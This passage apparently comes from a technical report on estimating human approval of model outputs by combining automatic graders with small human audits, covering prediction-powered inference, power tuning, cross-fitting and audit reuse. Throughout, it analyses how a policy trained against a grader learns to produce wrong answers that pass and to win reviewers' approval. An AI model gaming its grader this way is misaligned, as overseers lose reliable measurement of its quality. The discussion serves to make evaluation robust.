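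Automatic graders that predate language models saved far less. In *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) collected 10,000 human judgements of summaries and answers to questions. They combined these with word-overlap and sentence-similarity scores, using what amounts to the tuned estimate. The efficiency factor was between 1.08 and 1.15, which means labelling costs fell by 7% to 13%.

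The published counts show why ROUGE-L, one of these metrics, was so weak. It measures how much wording an answer shares with a reference answer, and most correct answers used different words. Only 285 of the 1,100 distinct answers that people judged correct scored above 0.5, as did 19 of the 355 incorrect answers. As a pass/fail grader with that cut-off, ROUGE-L would have p = 0.26 and q = 0.95, for an efficiency factor of about 1.05. The savings are almost as small as with the late-stage constructed grader, which had the opposite fault of passing nearly everything.

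The human labels were also noisy. For most questions, disagreement between annotators contributed about as much variance as real differences between outputs. Chaganty and colleagues estimated that removing this noise would have raised the factor to between 1.42 and 1.69 with the same metrics. A metric that perfectly matched the average human judgement would have raised it to between 2.38 and 7.25 with the same annotators. Asking annotators to correct a summary instead of rating it cut the relative noise to about a third, but each correction cost $0.40 instead of $0.15 and measured something slightly different.

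### Low savings with and without optimization

A capability gap can reduce the savings even when the grader's error rates stay the same. A grader with p = q = 0.9 has an efficiency factor of 2.7 for a policy with 60% approval, 1.6 for one with 90% and 1.3 for one with 95%. At 95% approval, the policy's failures are rarer than the grader's mistakes. This loss matters less than it seems, because a nearly perfect policy also needs fewer human verdicts for the same precision. With 200 verdicts and no grader, the 95% confidence interval is ±6.8 percentage points at 60% approval and ±3.0 at 95% approval.

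Optimization instead changes which mistakes the grader makes. Suppose the grader starts in the second row of the table of 1,000 outputs, with its mistakes split evenly. Training against it teaches the policy to write bad answers that pass, which moves the grader to the third row. Approval and agreement both stay at 90%, and the limit set by the capability gap stays at 1.8, but the actual factor falls from 1.25 to 1.04.

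The two causes are hard to tell apart from p and q alone, because q can also fall when a policy becomes stronger. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 models that generated answers with 15 that checked them. As the generators became stronger, the checkers accepted nearly all of the correct answers, but their ability to catch wrong ones depended heavily on the generator. Stronger generators made fewer obvious errors, such as contradicting themselves. To separate the causes, a team could audit an equally capable policy trained without the grader. If the grader catches far more of that policy's bad outputs, optimization is the more likely explanation.

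Both causes can operate together. Chaganty and colleagues describe an earlier summarization competition in which developers tuned their systems for ROUGE until the scores matched those of human-written summaries, although human ratings of the systems had hardly improved. ROUGE was already a weak grader, and the tuning made its scores even less informative.

### Ways around the limit

The most direct way around the limit is to use a grader that makes far fewer mistakes than the policy. One example is Yang and colleagues' judge of factual answers, which had reference answers to work from. For the trained policies' responses, the formula above gives a maximum factor of 9.2, and the actual factor was 5.2.

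A stronger judge helps less when the target is human preference. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 68% of chatbot comparisons from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). If each side won half of the comparisons and the judge's errors fell evenly on both, the efficiency factor would be about 1.16. GPT-5.2 is much newer than most of the chatbots in that dataset, so disagreement between people is a likelier cause of the errors than a lack of capability. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that even a highly accurate judge cannot reproduce individual noisy preferences.

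A team with enough labelled data could train a specialized grader. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) write in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* that fine-tuned judges can outperform prompted frontier models while being smaller and less prone to common biases. However, Chaganty and colleagues found that learned metrics had trouble generalizing to systems they were not trained on, which would include a newly optimized policy.

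Reference answers help only if they are right and the grader follows them. In Chaganty and colleagues' data, annotators judged just 73.5% of the reference answers correct, about two points above the best system. A grader that relied on those references would have had much the same problem as a judge no better than the policy. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports that a judge's own knowledge can lead it to grade incorrectly even when it has a reference. Tools avoid some of these problems. A grader that runs a program's tests doesn't need to be able to write the program, although it will miss any fault that the tests don't cover.

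Some tasks are also easier to check than to do. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models checked their own solutions to difficult mathematics problems step by step. On most problems, they agreed with human annotators on a larger share of the steps than they had written correctly. In Dorner's terms, the agreement rate exceeded b, so the factor-of-two limit didn't apply, even though each model was grading itself. The savings could still have been small, because the agreement rate doesn't guarantee a minimum saving.

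*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) explains that checking an answer can be harder than producing one. If a question has only one correct answer, anyone who can produce it can check a proposed answer by comparing the two. But if a question has many correct answers, producing one may be easy while judging a borderline case is hard. Tan et al. (2025) found that GPT-4o did only slightly better than random guessing on *JudgeBench*, a benchmark built to challenge model judges.

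Sampling differently can also help, because a judge that is weaker overall may be stronger in certain subjects. Dorner and colleagues therefore calculated a separate factor for each of the 57 subjects in MMLU. When GPT-4 judged Claude or Llama 3.1 405B, both stronger models, the factor stayed below 2 in every subject. When GPT-4 was the model being judged, the factor exceeded 2 in six subjects with Claude as the judge and in one with Llama.

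The team can raise the factor further by using the grades to choose which outputs to audit. In the second row of the table, the grader fails 100 of the 1,000 outputs. If the team drew about 20% of its audit from those 100 and reweighted the results, the factor would rise from 1.25 to 1.37. The gain is modest because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from bad outputs among the 900 that pass.

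Finally, a team can add assumptions about the grader. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's true- and false-positive rates into the estimate. Dorner's theorem assumes p and q are unknown, so a team with reliable outside information about them could beat its limit. If the team knew both exactly, and J was not zero, it could determine b closely from a large pool of grades without further human verdicts. But optimization changes these rates. In the constructed pass/fail example, a team that assumed p and q were still 0.90 at the midway stage would estimate human approval at 99.5%, when the true figure was 70%.

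## Power tuning when human labels are few

The efficiency factors given so far for tuned estimates ignore the efficiency lost by estimating the best weight, λ*, from the audit. This loss matters most when the audit contains only a few dozen human verdicts, as it may if a team audits every checkpoint of a training run.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic wrote that their tuned intervals "always improve on classical intervals using only the labeled data". Mani, Xu, Lipton and Oberst test this claim in *No Free Lunch*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They work out the exact variance of a tuned estimate for any audit size, assuming an unlimited pool of automatic grades. When the audit is small and the grades correlate weakly with human verdicts, the tuned estimate has higher variance than the human-only estimate.

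### What it costs to estimate the weight

The exact calculation applies to cross-fitting, which keeps the weight separate from the verdicts it multiplies. The team splits its audit at random into two halves. It estimates the weight from the first half and uses it to estimate approval from the second, then swaps the halves and averages the two estimates. As Chen and colleagues point out, the tuned estimate is unbiased for any weight that doesn't depend on the human verdicts, and cross-fitting meets that condition within each half.

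A very large pool reveals the variance of the grades, so the covariance is the only part of λ* that the team must estimate from human verdicts. Mani and colleagues show that

variance of the cross-fitted estimate = human-only variance − gain + loss + cross-term

where

human-only variance = σ_Y²/n

gain = (σ_YF)²/(nσ_F²)

loss = (average squared error of the estimated covariance)/(nσ_F²)

cross-term = 2(κ − 2μσ_YF)²/(n²σ_F⁴)

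Here μ is the average grade and κ is the covariance between the human verdict and the square of the grade. The gain is what the team would save if it knew λ*. The loss comes from estimating the covariance with only n/2 verdicts. The cross-term arises because each half supplies the other's weight, which makes the two estimates slightly correlated. If the average squared error of the estimated covariance exceeds the square of the true covariance, the loss exceeds the gain and the team would do better to ignore the grader.

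For pass/fail grades, all these quantities can be calculated from b, p and q. Midway through training in the constructed pass/fail example, the gain is 0.177 of the human-only variance at every audit size. With 20 verdicts, the loss is 0.191 and the cross-term is 0.119, so the tuned variance is 1 − 0.177 + 0.191 + 0.119 = 1.13 times the human-only variance, and using the grader makes the audit less precise. With 100 verdicts, the loss falls to 0.036 and the cross-term to 0.024, so the ratio is 0.88 and the same grader makes the audit more precise.

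### The correlation needed to break even

If verdicts and grades are jointly normal, the cross-term is zero and the loss depends only on ρ and n. Cross-fitted tuning then beats the human-only estimate when

|ρ| > 1/√(n/2 − 2)

The team can also estimate the weight from the whole audit and apply it to that same audit, as the original PPI++ procedure does. This single-sample version uses twice as many verdicts to estimate the covariance, so for normal data its threshold is lower:

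|ρ| > 1/√(n − 2)

The second result has a precedent in simulation research. Mani and colleagues note that Lavenberg and Welch derived the matching variance penalty for control variates in 1981.

| Audit size n | Threshold for \|ρ\|, single-sample | Threshold for \|ρ\|, cross-fitted | Extra variance from useless grades, cross-fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 11.1% |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 4.2% |
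| 100 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 2.0% |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.5% |

In the constructed example, the correlations of 0.79 before training and 0.42 midway exceed every threshold in the table. The late-stage correlation of 0.13 is too low for either version with 20 or 50 verdicts. It is high enough for only the single-sample version with 100 verdicts, and for both versions with 400. A limited pool of grades barely changes these thresholds. With 50 verdicts and 500 grades, the single-sample threshold rises from 0.144 to 0.146.

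The last column covers grades that are statistically independent of the verdicts. Cross-fitting then multiplies the variance by 1 + 2/(n − 2), or n/(n − 2), whether or not the data are normal. An audit of n outputs is therefore exactly as precise as n − 2 human verdicts without the grader.

### Skewed pass/fail grades

Pass/fail grades are not normal, and the thresholds are too optimistic when nearly every output passes. The exact formula gives these efficiency factors for the constructed example, with a very large pool of grades:

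| Estimate | Before | Midway | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-fitted, 20 verdicts | 2.26 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Cross-fitted, 50 verdicts | 2.54 | 1.06 | 0.93 |
| Cross-fitted, 100 verdicts | 2.63 | 1.13 | 0.97 |
| Cross-fitted, 400 verdicts | 2.69 | 1.19 | 1.00 |
| Best weight known in advance | 2.71 | 1.21 | 1.02 |
| Plain estimate, any audit size | 2.41 | 1.13 | 0.98 |

By the normal threshold, cross-fitted tuning should start to help at about 16 verdicts midway through training, but the exact formula gives about 35. Late in training, the normal threshold is about 130 verdicts, and the exact formula gives about 300.

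The difference arises because failed outputs are scarce. Late in training the grader fails only 22 of every 1,000 outputs, so half of a 20-output audit, or ten outputs, contains no failed output 80% of the time, and the estimated weight is then zero. If the grader instead fails one of the ten, and people reject that output and two others, the estimated covariance is 0.078 and the estimated weight is 3.6, about nine times the best value of 0.39.

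With 20 verdicts, the plain estimate is more precise than the cross-fitted one at all three stages because its weight is fixed at 1 and doesn't have to be estimated. But the plain estimate is riskier. With the coin-like grader described earlier, whose verdicts are almost random but evenly split between passes and fails, a plain estimate from 20 audited outputs is only as precise as one from about 9 human verdicts alone, while the cross-fitted estimate is as precise as one from 18.

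On real data, tuning also needed larger audits than the normal thresholds imply. Mani and colleagues used a protein dataset with binary outcomes and predictions from AlphaFold, a model that predicts protein structures. They drew small audits at random 50,000 times, treated the remaining cases as the pool and took the average over the full dataset as the truth. The predictions had a 0.81 correlation with the true outcomes. By the normal thresholds, tuning should have helped from 4 labels in the single-sample version and from 8 with cross-fitting, but the single-sample version beat the human-only estimate from 10 labels and the cross-fitted version from 20. On a second dataset, about galaxies, the corresponding figures were 6 and 12.

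### Why the reported interval is always narrower

In these experiments the single-sample version tended to have the smaller error, so cross-fitting may look like a poor choice. The trouble with the single-sample version is its confidence interval. The usual variance formula treats the weight as if the team had fixed it in advance. For a very large pool, it is

reported variance = (estimated σ_Y² + λ²σ_F² − 2λ × estimated σ_YF)/n

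Replacing λ with its estimate, the estimated covariance divided by σ_F², leaves

reported variance = (estimated σ_Y² − (estimated σ_YF)²/σ_F²)/n

The estimated variance after tuning is the human-only variance minus a squared term, so it can never be larger than the human-only variance. Even if the grades are useless, the estimated covariance will almost never be exactly zero in a small audit, so a chance pattern in the data shrinks the interval while the true precision gets worse.

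For normal data we can calculate the size of the error. The square of the estimated covariance is, on average, the square of the true covariance plus the average squared error. So, on average,

true variance = human-only variance − gain + loss

reported variance = human-only variance − gain − loss

With 20 verdicts and useless grades, the average reported variance is 10% below the true variance. With 20 verdicts and a correlation of 0.81, it is about 40% below. The gap is proportionally larger for a good grader because the true variance is smaller, so the same kind of error makes up a larger share of it.

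A second common formula uses the variance of Y − λF in the audit. When the pool is very large, it also gives a narrower interval than human labels alone, unless the variance of the grades in the audit is more than twice its true value.

In the AlphaFold experiment, with 20 labels and the original predictions, the single-sample intervals contained the true average only 87% of the time, substantially less often than the cross-fitted or human-only intervals. When Mani and colleagues added noise to the predictions, which lowered the correlation to 0.48, both kinds of tuned interval widened. The cross-fitted intervals then matched the coverage of the human-only ones, but the single-sample intervals still had lower coverage.

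The single-sample estimate is also slightly biased, because the weight depends on the same outputs as the averages it multiplies. For pass/fail grades and a very large pool, the bias formula in *No Free Lunch* reduces to

bias = λ*(2g − 1)/n

where g is the grader's pass rate. Midway through training in the constructed example, an audit of 20 would overstate approval by 2.5 percentage points on average. An audit of 200 would overstate it by a quarter of a point, which is negligible next to the sampling error.

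Reusing labels does more damage when the team uses them to fit a whole predictor than when it uses them to tune one weight. Lee and Kim simulated fitting a predictor this way on 500 cases, with intervals meant to cover the truth 95% of the time. The intervals covered it about 58% of the time when 10% of the cases had labels, 84% when 20% did, and 91% when 30% did. With cross-fitting, coverage was slightly low when 10% of the cases had labels and close to 95% when 20% or more did. A team that recalibrates or fine-tunes its grader on the audit verdicts therefore has more reason to split the audit than one that only tunes λ.

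### How far the guarantee still holds

The formal guarantee behind PPI++ applies to large samples, so the finite-sample results do not contradict it. Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026), in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*, extend the guarantee beyond averages to many other quantities, including a classifier's true- and false-positive rates. Their proof requires the estimated weight to converge to the best one as the sample grows. They also warn that rival estimators with stronger asymptotic guarantees may not perform better in finite samples. Similarly, tuned estimates may not perform better than human-only ones in finite samples.

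The size of the loss also favours the defenders of PPI++. As the audit grows, the gain shrinks in proportion to 1/n, like the human-only variance, while the loss and the cross-term shrink in proportion to 1/n². Estimating the weight is therefore equivalent to losing a roughly constant number of verdicts. In the constructed example, that number is between 4 and 9 at every stage and audit size in the table, which is serious for an audit of 20 but hardly matters for one of 400.

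For this reason, the plain-language summary of *No Free Lunch* goes too far when it says the guarantee holds only with so many labels that the team no longer needs a grader. Before training, the constructed grader makes 400 verdicts as precise as about 1,075, and even the weaker grader midway through training improves precision once there are more than about 35 verdicts. The criticism is fairer for a badly degraded grader. By the normal threshold, cross-fitting needs an audit larger than 2/ρ² + 4, so halving the correlation roughly quadruples the number of verdicts required. Even when the audit is large enough, such a grader saves very little.

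If a team decides whether to use the grader by checking the correlation in the same small audit, the decision is unreliable because it depends on the same noisy covariance. Mani and colleagues recommend stating in advance what range of grader quality is plausible. For pass/fail grades, this means a range for the grader's pass rate and for how often people agree with its passes and with its fails. The team can then calculate which estimate would be most precise across that range. In Mani and colleagues' illustration, no method was best throughout the range with 20 labels, but cross-fitted tuning was best with 50. If the team has just trained a policy against the grader, the range should include the possibility that the grader catches a much smaller share of bad outputs than it did in earlier audits.

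### Using a weight from outside the audit

One simple remedy is to reuse the weight from an earlier audit and collect fresh verdicts for everything else. The new estimate stays unbiased because the old weight doesn't depend on the new verdicts. In the constructed example, the best weight before training is 0.79. Reusing it would give an efficiency factor of 1.20 midway through training, close to the best possible 1.21, and 1.00 late in training. With 20 verdicts, the cross-fitted estimates would give only 0.88 midway and 0.81 late.

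An old weight is less safe if the grades lose their correlation with the human verdicts but keep their spread. For the coin-like grader, a weight of 0.79 would give a factor of 0.60, so the audit would waste two fifths of its verdicts. The team can see from the pool of automatic grades whether the grader's pass rate is approaching 100% or staying near 50%, but not whether the correlation has fallen.

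### Shrinking the weight

A team can also multiply the estimated weight by a factor s between 0 and 1. With the gain, loss and cross-term measured as shares of the human-only variance, this changes that variance by

−2s × gain + s² × (gain + loss + cross-term)

The best choice is s = gain/(gain + loss + cross-term), and at this value the cross-fitted estimate is never less precise than the human-only one. Midway through training with 20 verdicts, the best s is 0.36, which would raise the efficiency factor from 0.88 to 1.07. But the gain is ρ², so the best s depends on ρ, a correlation the team doesn't know. A rough guess would often be good enough, since any s between zero and twice the best value gives a more precise estimate than ignoring the grader.

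Arawjo's open-source package evalstats automates a version of this idea. It shrinks the estimated weight towards a target, then widens the confidence interval to account for the uncertainty in the weight, which the usual single-sample formula leaves out. Shrinkage reduces the problem without removing it, because the package estimates the target from the same few human labels.

### Pooling labels across tasks

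Teams often evaluate many related tasks at once, such as several categories of prompt, with only a few human labels for each. In *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation*, Li and Ignatiadis correct the automatic predictions within each task, then use information from all the tasks to stabilize each task's estimate.

Averaging the rectifiers across tasks would be a mistake. Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026) point out in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* that the average is biased for individual tasks when the grader's error differs between them. An optimized policy could easily produce such differences, as with the teaching system whose games looked good but didn't work.

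Emmenegger and colleagues fit a conversion from grades to expected human verdicts, using the labels from every task except the one they want to estimate. They then apply it to the remaining task and calculate the rectifier from that task's own labels. If the tasks have little in common, the converted grades may be less useful, but the rectifier still corrects their average error. A second version of the method relies more on the estimated task's own labels when the tasks differ too much.

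A test of the approach used language models' answers to questions about the 2024 US presidential election to find out whether an answer changed in substance when the prompt mentioned the user's demographics or politics. Both GPT-5 mini and people rated the differences. Learning the conversion from other comparisons substantially narrowed the intervals when human ratings were scarce.

According to their theory, pooling has no advantage over ordinary power tuning in large samples if the conversion only shifts and rescales the grades. Gains in large samples require a curved relationship between grades and human verdicts, for example if a rise from 8 to 9 out of 10 means much more to people than a rise from 3 to 4. A pass/fail grade has only two values, so any conversion of it is a shift and a rescaling. For such graders, pooling can help only in small samples, mainly by supplying a sensible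 weight, so the team doesn't have to estimate one from a handful of verdicts.

### The smallest usable audit

With too few human labels, no choice of weight makes the interval dependable. Evalstats reports no statistics with fewer than 15. Arawjo chose this cut-off partly because, in his simulations, false positives were hardest to control at about that size without losing the ability to detect real effects. He also cites *Regression for the Mean*, in which Eyre and Madras found that prediction-powered estimates perform poorly with very few labels. With 15 or more, evalstats chooses an interval method based on the sample size and type of data, favoring methods whose coverage is slightly above the stated level.

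The cut-off concerns whether the intervals are trustworthy, but a grader may still save nothing at that sample size. With 15 verdicts, normal data and single-sample tuning, the correlation must exceed 0.28 to break even. Arawjo's rule that ρ² should be at least 0.4 requires a correlation of about 0.63, which is above the break-even point even for an audit this small. The constructed grader meets the rule before training but not at either later stage.

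## Reusing an audit after the model has changed

A prediction-powered interval can stay valid even when the grader becomes useless, because a fresh random audit measures whatever errors the grader now makes. Validity depends on how the team collects and uses the human verdicts. Exploiting the grader does not in itself break the conditions below, but a team that optimizes its policy can break them in several ways.

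| What a valid interval requires | How the condition can fail |
|---|---|
| The audited outputs are a random draw from the policy being evaluated | Training produces a new policy, and the team keeps using the old audit |
| Nobody fitted the grader or the policy to the audit verdicts | The team feeds the verdicts back into training |
| The team fixed the policy and the audit size without looking at the estimate | The team picks the checkpoint with the best estimate, or stops auditing when the estimate looks good |
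| The audit is large enough for the normal approximation | The policy finds an exploit too rare to appear in the audit |
| Human verdicts are the quantity the team wants to know | The policy learns to win approval for wrong answers |

Even if outputs are drawn at random for review, the completed verdicts may not be a random sample. In the set-up that Chen and colleagues analyse, whether an output has a human verdict must not depend on the verdict or the grade. This condition can fail if training makes answers longer and reviewers skip those they cannot finish in time.

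### An old correction on new grades

Suppose the question-answering team audits its policy before training and then reuses that audit for later checkpoints, collecting only new automatic grades. In the three-stage example, people approve 60% of outputs before training and the grader passes 58%, so the average correction is +0.02. Midway through training, people approve 70% and the grader passes 89.6%, so the correction should be about −0.20. Reusing the old correction gives an estimate of 0.896 + 0.02 = 0.916, which is further from the true 0.70 than the uncorrected 0.896. The old correction moves the estimate in the wrong direction because the grader used to pass slightly too few outputs and now passes far too many.

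| Estimate of human approval | Midway | Late |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| Raw grades | 89.6% | 97.8% |
| Plain estimate, audit from before training | 91.6% | 99.8% |
| Tuned estimate (λ = 0.79), audit from before training | 84.9% | 91.4% |
| Human-only estimate, audit from before training | 60.0% | 60.0% |

The reported interval does not show that the estimate is wrong. With 200 audited outputs, the old differences between verdicts and grades imply a margin of about ±4.4 percentage points. The plain interval midway through training would therefore run from 87% to 96%, even though the true value is almost ten standard errors from the estimate.

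Power tuning does not fix this. The λ-weighted estimate is unbiased only if both of its average grades come from the same policy. With an old audit, they come from different policies and differ by 0.896 − 0.58 = 0.316, and λ determines how much of this difference enters the estimate. The tuned result looks more plausible than the plain one only because it mixes the new grades with the old policy's approval rate.

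An outdated weight does much less harm. As calculated earlier, reusing λ = 0.79 with fresh verdicts introduces no bias and loses almost no precision midway through training.

The error from reusing a plain correction is the old average of Y − F minus the new one. This formula does not include the correlation between grades and verdicts, so an old audit can become useless even if the grader still saves as many labels as before. In the earlier example of even inflation, a fresh audit removes the two-point offset, but an old audit leaves all of it in the estimate.

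Adding some new verdicts to the old ones reduces the error but does not eliminate it. If half of the audit comes from before training and half from midway, the average correction is −0.088 and the midway estimate is 0.81. A team that audits a few outputs at every checkpoint and pools the results would have this error throughout training.

### Corrections based on the grader's error rates

The Rogan–Gladen correction appears better suited to reuse. It needs only the grader's sensitivity p and specificity q, which could stay the same while the share of good outputs changes. If training had raised human approval from 60% to 70% and left p and q at 0.90, the grader would pass 66% of outputs. Using the old error rates, the correction would give (0.66 + 0.90 − 1)/0.80 = 0.70, the true rate, while the old plain correction would give 0.68. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* shows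 that the method remains valid when the judge's grade depends only on whether the answer is correct.

Optimizing against the grader violates that assumption, because the policy learns to produce wrong answers that pass. Fiedler derives the resulting error for large samples. With b as the new policy's approval rate and J = p + q − 1 taken from the old audit,

error = (b × change in p − (1 − b) × change in q) / J

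Between the first audit and the midway stage, p rises by 0.08 and q falls by 0.60. The error is (0.70 × 0.08 + 0.30 × 0.60)/0.80 = 0.295, which produces the estimate of 99.5% mentioned earlier. The two terms add here because optimization tends to raise p and lower q, both of which increase the grades. They would partly cancel if p and q moved in the same direction.

By the late stage, the same old rates would give an estimate of 110%, which is impossible, so the team would at least know that the rates had changed. With a sensitivity of 0.90, the grader could pass at most 90% of outputs even if all of them were good. The midway pass rate of 89.6% is just below that limit, so the team would get no such warning then.

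Updating the error rates once does not help much. If the team measures them midway and reuses them late in training, q has fallen by only another 0.25, but J is now 0.28. The error is (0.70 × 0.01 + 0.30 × 0.25)/0.28 = 0.29, about the same as before. Reusing the midway correction in the plain estimate would cause an error of only 0.08.

Once J is low, even small errors in the rates matter. Overstating q by 0.01 moves the Rogan–Gladen estimate by half a percentage point before training, one point midway through and six points late in training.

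A prediction-powered estimate cannot avoid this division. Fiedler proves that an audit of one policy gives an unbiased estimate for another with the same p and q only if the weight λ equals 1/J, which turns the formula into the Rogan–Gladen estimate. In the example, that weight is 1.25 before training, whereas the weight that minimizes variance is 0.79. A team can choose λ for precision only if it audits the policy it is evaluating.

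Fiedler also tested reuse on multiple-choice questions, applying error rates measured on Qwen 2.5 7B to Gemma 3 12B. On biology questions, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's. With Mistral Large as the judge, the raw grades put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and the Rogan–Gladen correction widened the gap to 33 points (95% interval 19 to 49). Tuned prediction-powered estimates, which used labels for both models, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 14 to 15 points.

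Most of those tuned intervals also missed the true difference. They all came from one random split of the questions, so the misses may reflect a single unlucky draw. Fiedler's simulations are better evidence about coverage. In those simulations, coverage stayed close to 95% for tuned estimates with separate labels for each model.

Checking whether the error rates have changed is worthwhile but not sufficient. On mathematics questions, the two models had almost identical true accuracies, and neither judge's J differed significantly between them. Yet the shared Rogan–Gladen correction put Gemma significantly behind with both judges, by 8.9 and 5.7 points.

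When the audit is fresh, the Rogan–Gladen method is valid but imprecise. In the Chatbot Arena data that Chen and colleagues used, its 90% intervals averaged 76 to 96 percentage points wide and always contained the true win rate. The tuned intervals were about a third as wide, and their coverage was close to the intended level. Raw grades failed badly, and their intervals never contained the true win rate in three of the six combinations of judge and model pair.

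A judge's error rates also help decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, test whether a model's failure rate is below a limit by converting that limit into a threshold for how often the judge flags outputs. They lower this threshold to allow for uncertainty about the judge's error rates. They accept less statistical power than prediction-powered versions of the test in exchange for explicit information about the judge's mistakes.

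The test assumes that the human-labelled and judge-labelled samples come from the same model. Suppose the limit is a 25% failure rate and the team uses p and q from before training. The grader would flag (1 − 0.90) + 0.80 × 0.25 = 30% of outputs from a model at the limit, and the allowance for uncertainty lowers the threshold to about 26%. Midway through training, the grader flags only 10.4% of outputs, so the policy passes easily even though 30% of its outputs are bad. With the correct midway rates, the threshold before any allowance would be 9%, and the policy would fail.

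*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* estimates the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, while keeping the error rates within a plausible range. The range comes from the current human labels, so it widens when labels are scarce. The method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other estimates that did not divide the data into groups, and by more when it grouped outputs by the judge's confidence. But the wrong range biases the result, so a team should not reuse the range from an earlier policy.

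### Audit verdicts that return to training

Because human verdicts are expensive, a team may want to use them to improve the grader as well as to measure the policy. In the extreme case, the retrained grader memorizes the verdicts for all 200 audited outputs and grades other outputs exactly as before. Y − F is then zero for every audited output, so the rectifier is zero and appears to have no uncertainty. With 5,000 grades at the midway stage, the team would report 89.6% ± 0.8 points when the truth is 70%.

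Real retraining is less extreme but has some of the same effect, because the grader fits the audited outputs better than new ones. Lee and Kim's simulations, described earlier, showed how far coverage can fall in this case and how much cross-fitting helps.

If the team uses the verdicts to train the policy, its next audit needs prompts that it has not used in training as well as new verdicts. Suppose the training raises human approval to 90% on the 200 audited prompts, where the grader now passes 95%, but leaves the policy at the midway stage on all other prompts. A second audit of the same 200 prompts would give an estimate of about 0.85, using a correction of −0.05 measured only on prompts used in training.

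### Choosing a checkpoint by its estimate

When a team picks the checkpoint with the highest estimate, that estimate is too high on average, even if each checkpoint's estimate is unbiased. Suppose people approve 70% of outputs at each of ten checkpoints, and the team audits 200 outputs from each with the midway grader. The tuned estimates have a standard error of 2.9 percentage points. The highest of ten independent estimates is on average 1.54 standard errors too high, so the team would report about 74.5% instead of 70%. The usual 95% interval for the selected checkpoint would contain its true approval rate only about 78% of the time.

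This error is proportional to the standard error, so it grows as the grader deteriorates. With 200 verdicts per checkpoint, it would be about 3.2 points with the grader from before training and 5 points with the late-stage grader.

The simplest remedy is to choose a checkpoint first and then audit it with new verdicts. If the team wants to keep the original audits, it can widen the intervals so that there is at least a 95% chance that all ten are correct. The standard Bonferroni adjustment does this by using 99.5% intervals, which increases the margin from ±5.8 points to ±8.3.

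Selecting a checkpoint by its automatic grades does much less damage if the human audit comes afterwards, because the audit is still a random sample of the chosen checkpoint's outputs. The only bias comes from reusing the grades that were used to select the checkpoint, and collecting new grades would remove it. With 5,000 grades per checkpoint and equally good checkpoints, this bias would be less than one percentage point.

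### Stopping when the result looks clear

A team might check its interval after every 20 verdicts and stop as soon as the interval excludes a target approval rate. At each check, an ordinary 95% interval has a 5% chance of excluding the true value. Over ten equally spaced checks, the chance of at least one such error is about 19%, if the normal approximation holds.

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals designed for repeated checks. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) contrasts the two guarantees. An ordinary interval has its stated coverage at one sample size chosen in advance. For a confidence sequence C₁, C₂, …, the guarantee covers every sample size at once:

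P(true value is in C_t for every t) ≥ 95%

The team can therefore look as often as it likes and stop for any reason based on the data.

*Prediction-Powered E-Values* (2025) constructs confidence sequences from human verdicts and automatic predictions. For each candidate approval rate, the method keeps a running product that starts at 1. Each new output multiplies the product by a factor e(Y), chosen so that its average is at most 1 if the candidate is correct. By Ville's inequality, the product for the true rate then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. At any time, the confidence sequence contains the candidates whose products have not reached 20.

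The grader supplies a factor for outputs without a human verdict. If the team audits an output with probability π, the factor is e(F) when it does not audit and [e(Y) − (1 − π)e(F)]/π when it does. Averaged over the random decision to audit, this gives

π × [e(Y) − (1 − π)e(F)]/π + (1 − π) × e(F) = e(Y)

The guarantee therefore holds however bad the grades are. Because the factors cannot be negative, they can depend only weakly on each output when audits are rare. If the team audits 4% of outputs, the largest value of e can exceed the smallest by only about 4%, so evidence builds up slowly.

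Other sequences are simpler but can be very wide. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) builds one sequence for the average grade and another for the average correction, then adds them. The width depends on the number of outputs and the audit probability, and does not shrink when the grader agrees with people. For a team that audits 200 of 5,000 outputs, the margin would exceed ±90 percentage points. The approach is more practical when the team audits a large share of outputs. It also suits choosing among several checkpoints, because the team can stop once the best one's interval no longer overlaps with the others.

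Many sequences used in practice are approximate. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) distinguishes sequences that are valid in finite samples from asymptotic ones, which rely on large-sample approximations. A common asymptotic version is about 1.5 times as wide as an ordinary interval at the sample size it is designed for, so the midway margin with 200 verdicts would grow from ±5.8 points to about ±8.9. If the team plans exactly ten equally spaced checks, a standard cut-off from clinical trials gives ±7.5.

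All of these methods require the policy to stay fixed during the audit. If training continues while reviewers work, their verdicts apply to different policies, so there is no single approval rate for the sequence to cover.

### Disagreements too rare for the audit to catch

An audit can also seem more precise than it is when the grader is very accurate. Suppose people approve 95% of a policy's outputs, and the grader passes all of these and another 1% of outputs, which people reject, perhaps because the policy has just begun to find an exploit. An audit of 100 outputs would then have a 37% chance (0.99^100) of finding no disagreement.

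When an audit finds no disagreements, the measured rectifier and its measured variance are both zero. With 5,000 grades, the team would report about 96% ± 0.5 points, which excludes the true value. In the other 63% of audits, at least one disagreement appears and the interval is usually wide enough to include the true value. The supposed 95% interval therefore covers the true value only about 63% of the time.

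The normal approximation fails here because almost all the uncertainty comes from events that the audit may not contain. An exact binomial calculation is safer. If 100 audited outputs show no disagreement, the true disagreement rate could still be as high as 3% at the 95% confidence level. The team should allow for an error of that size instead of treating the correction as zero.

### When optimization misleads the reviewers

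A prediction-powered interval covers the share of outputs that people would approve under the conditions of the audit. If people approve wrong answers, the rectifier adjusts the grades towards those mistaken verdicts.

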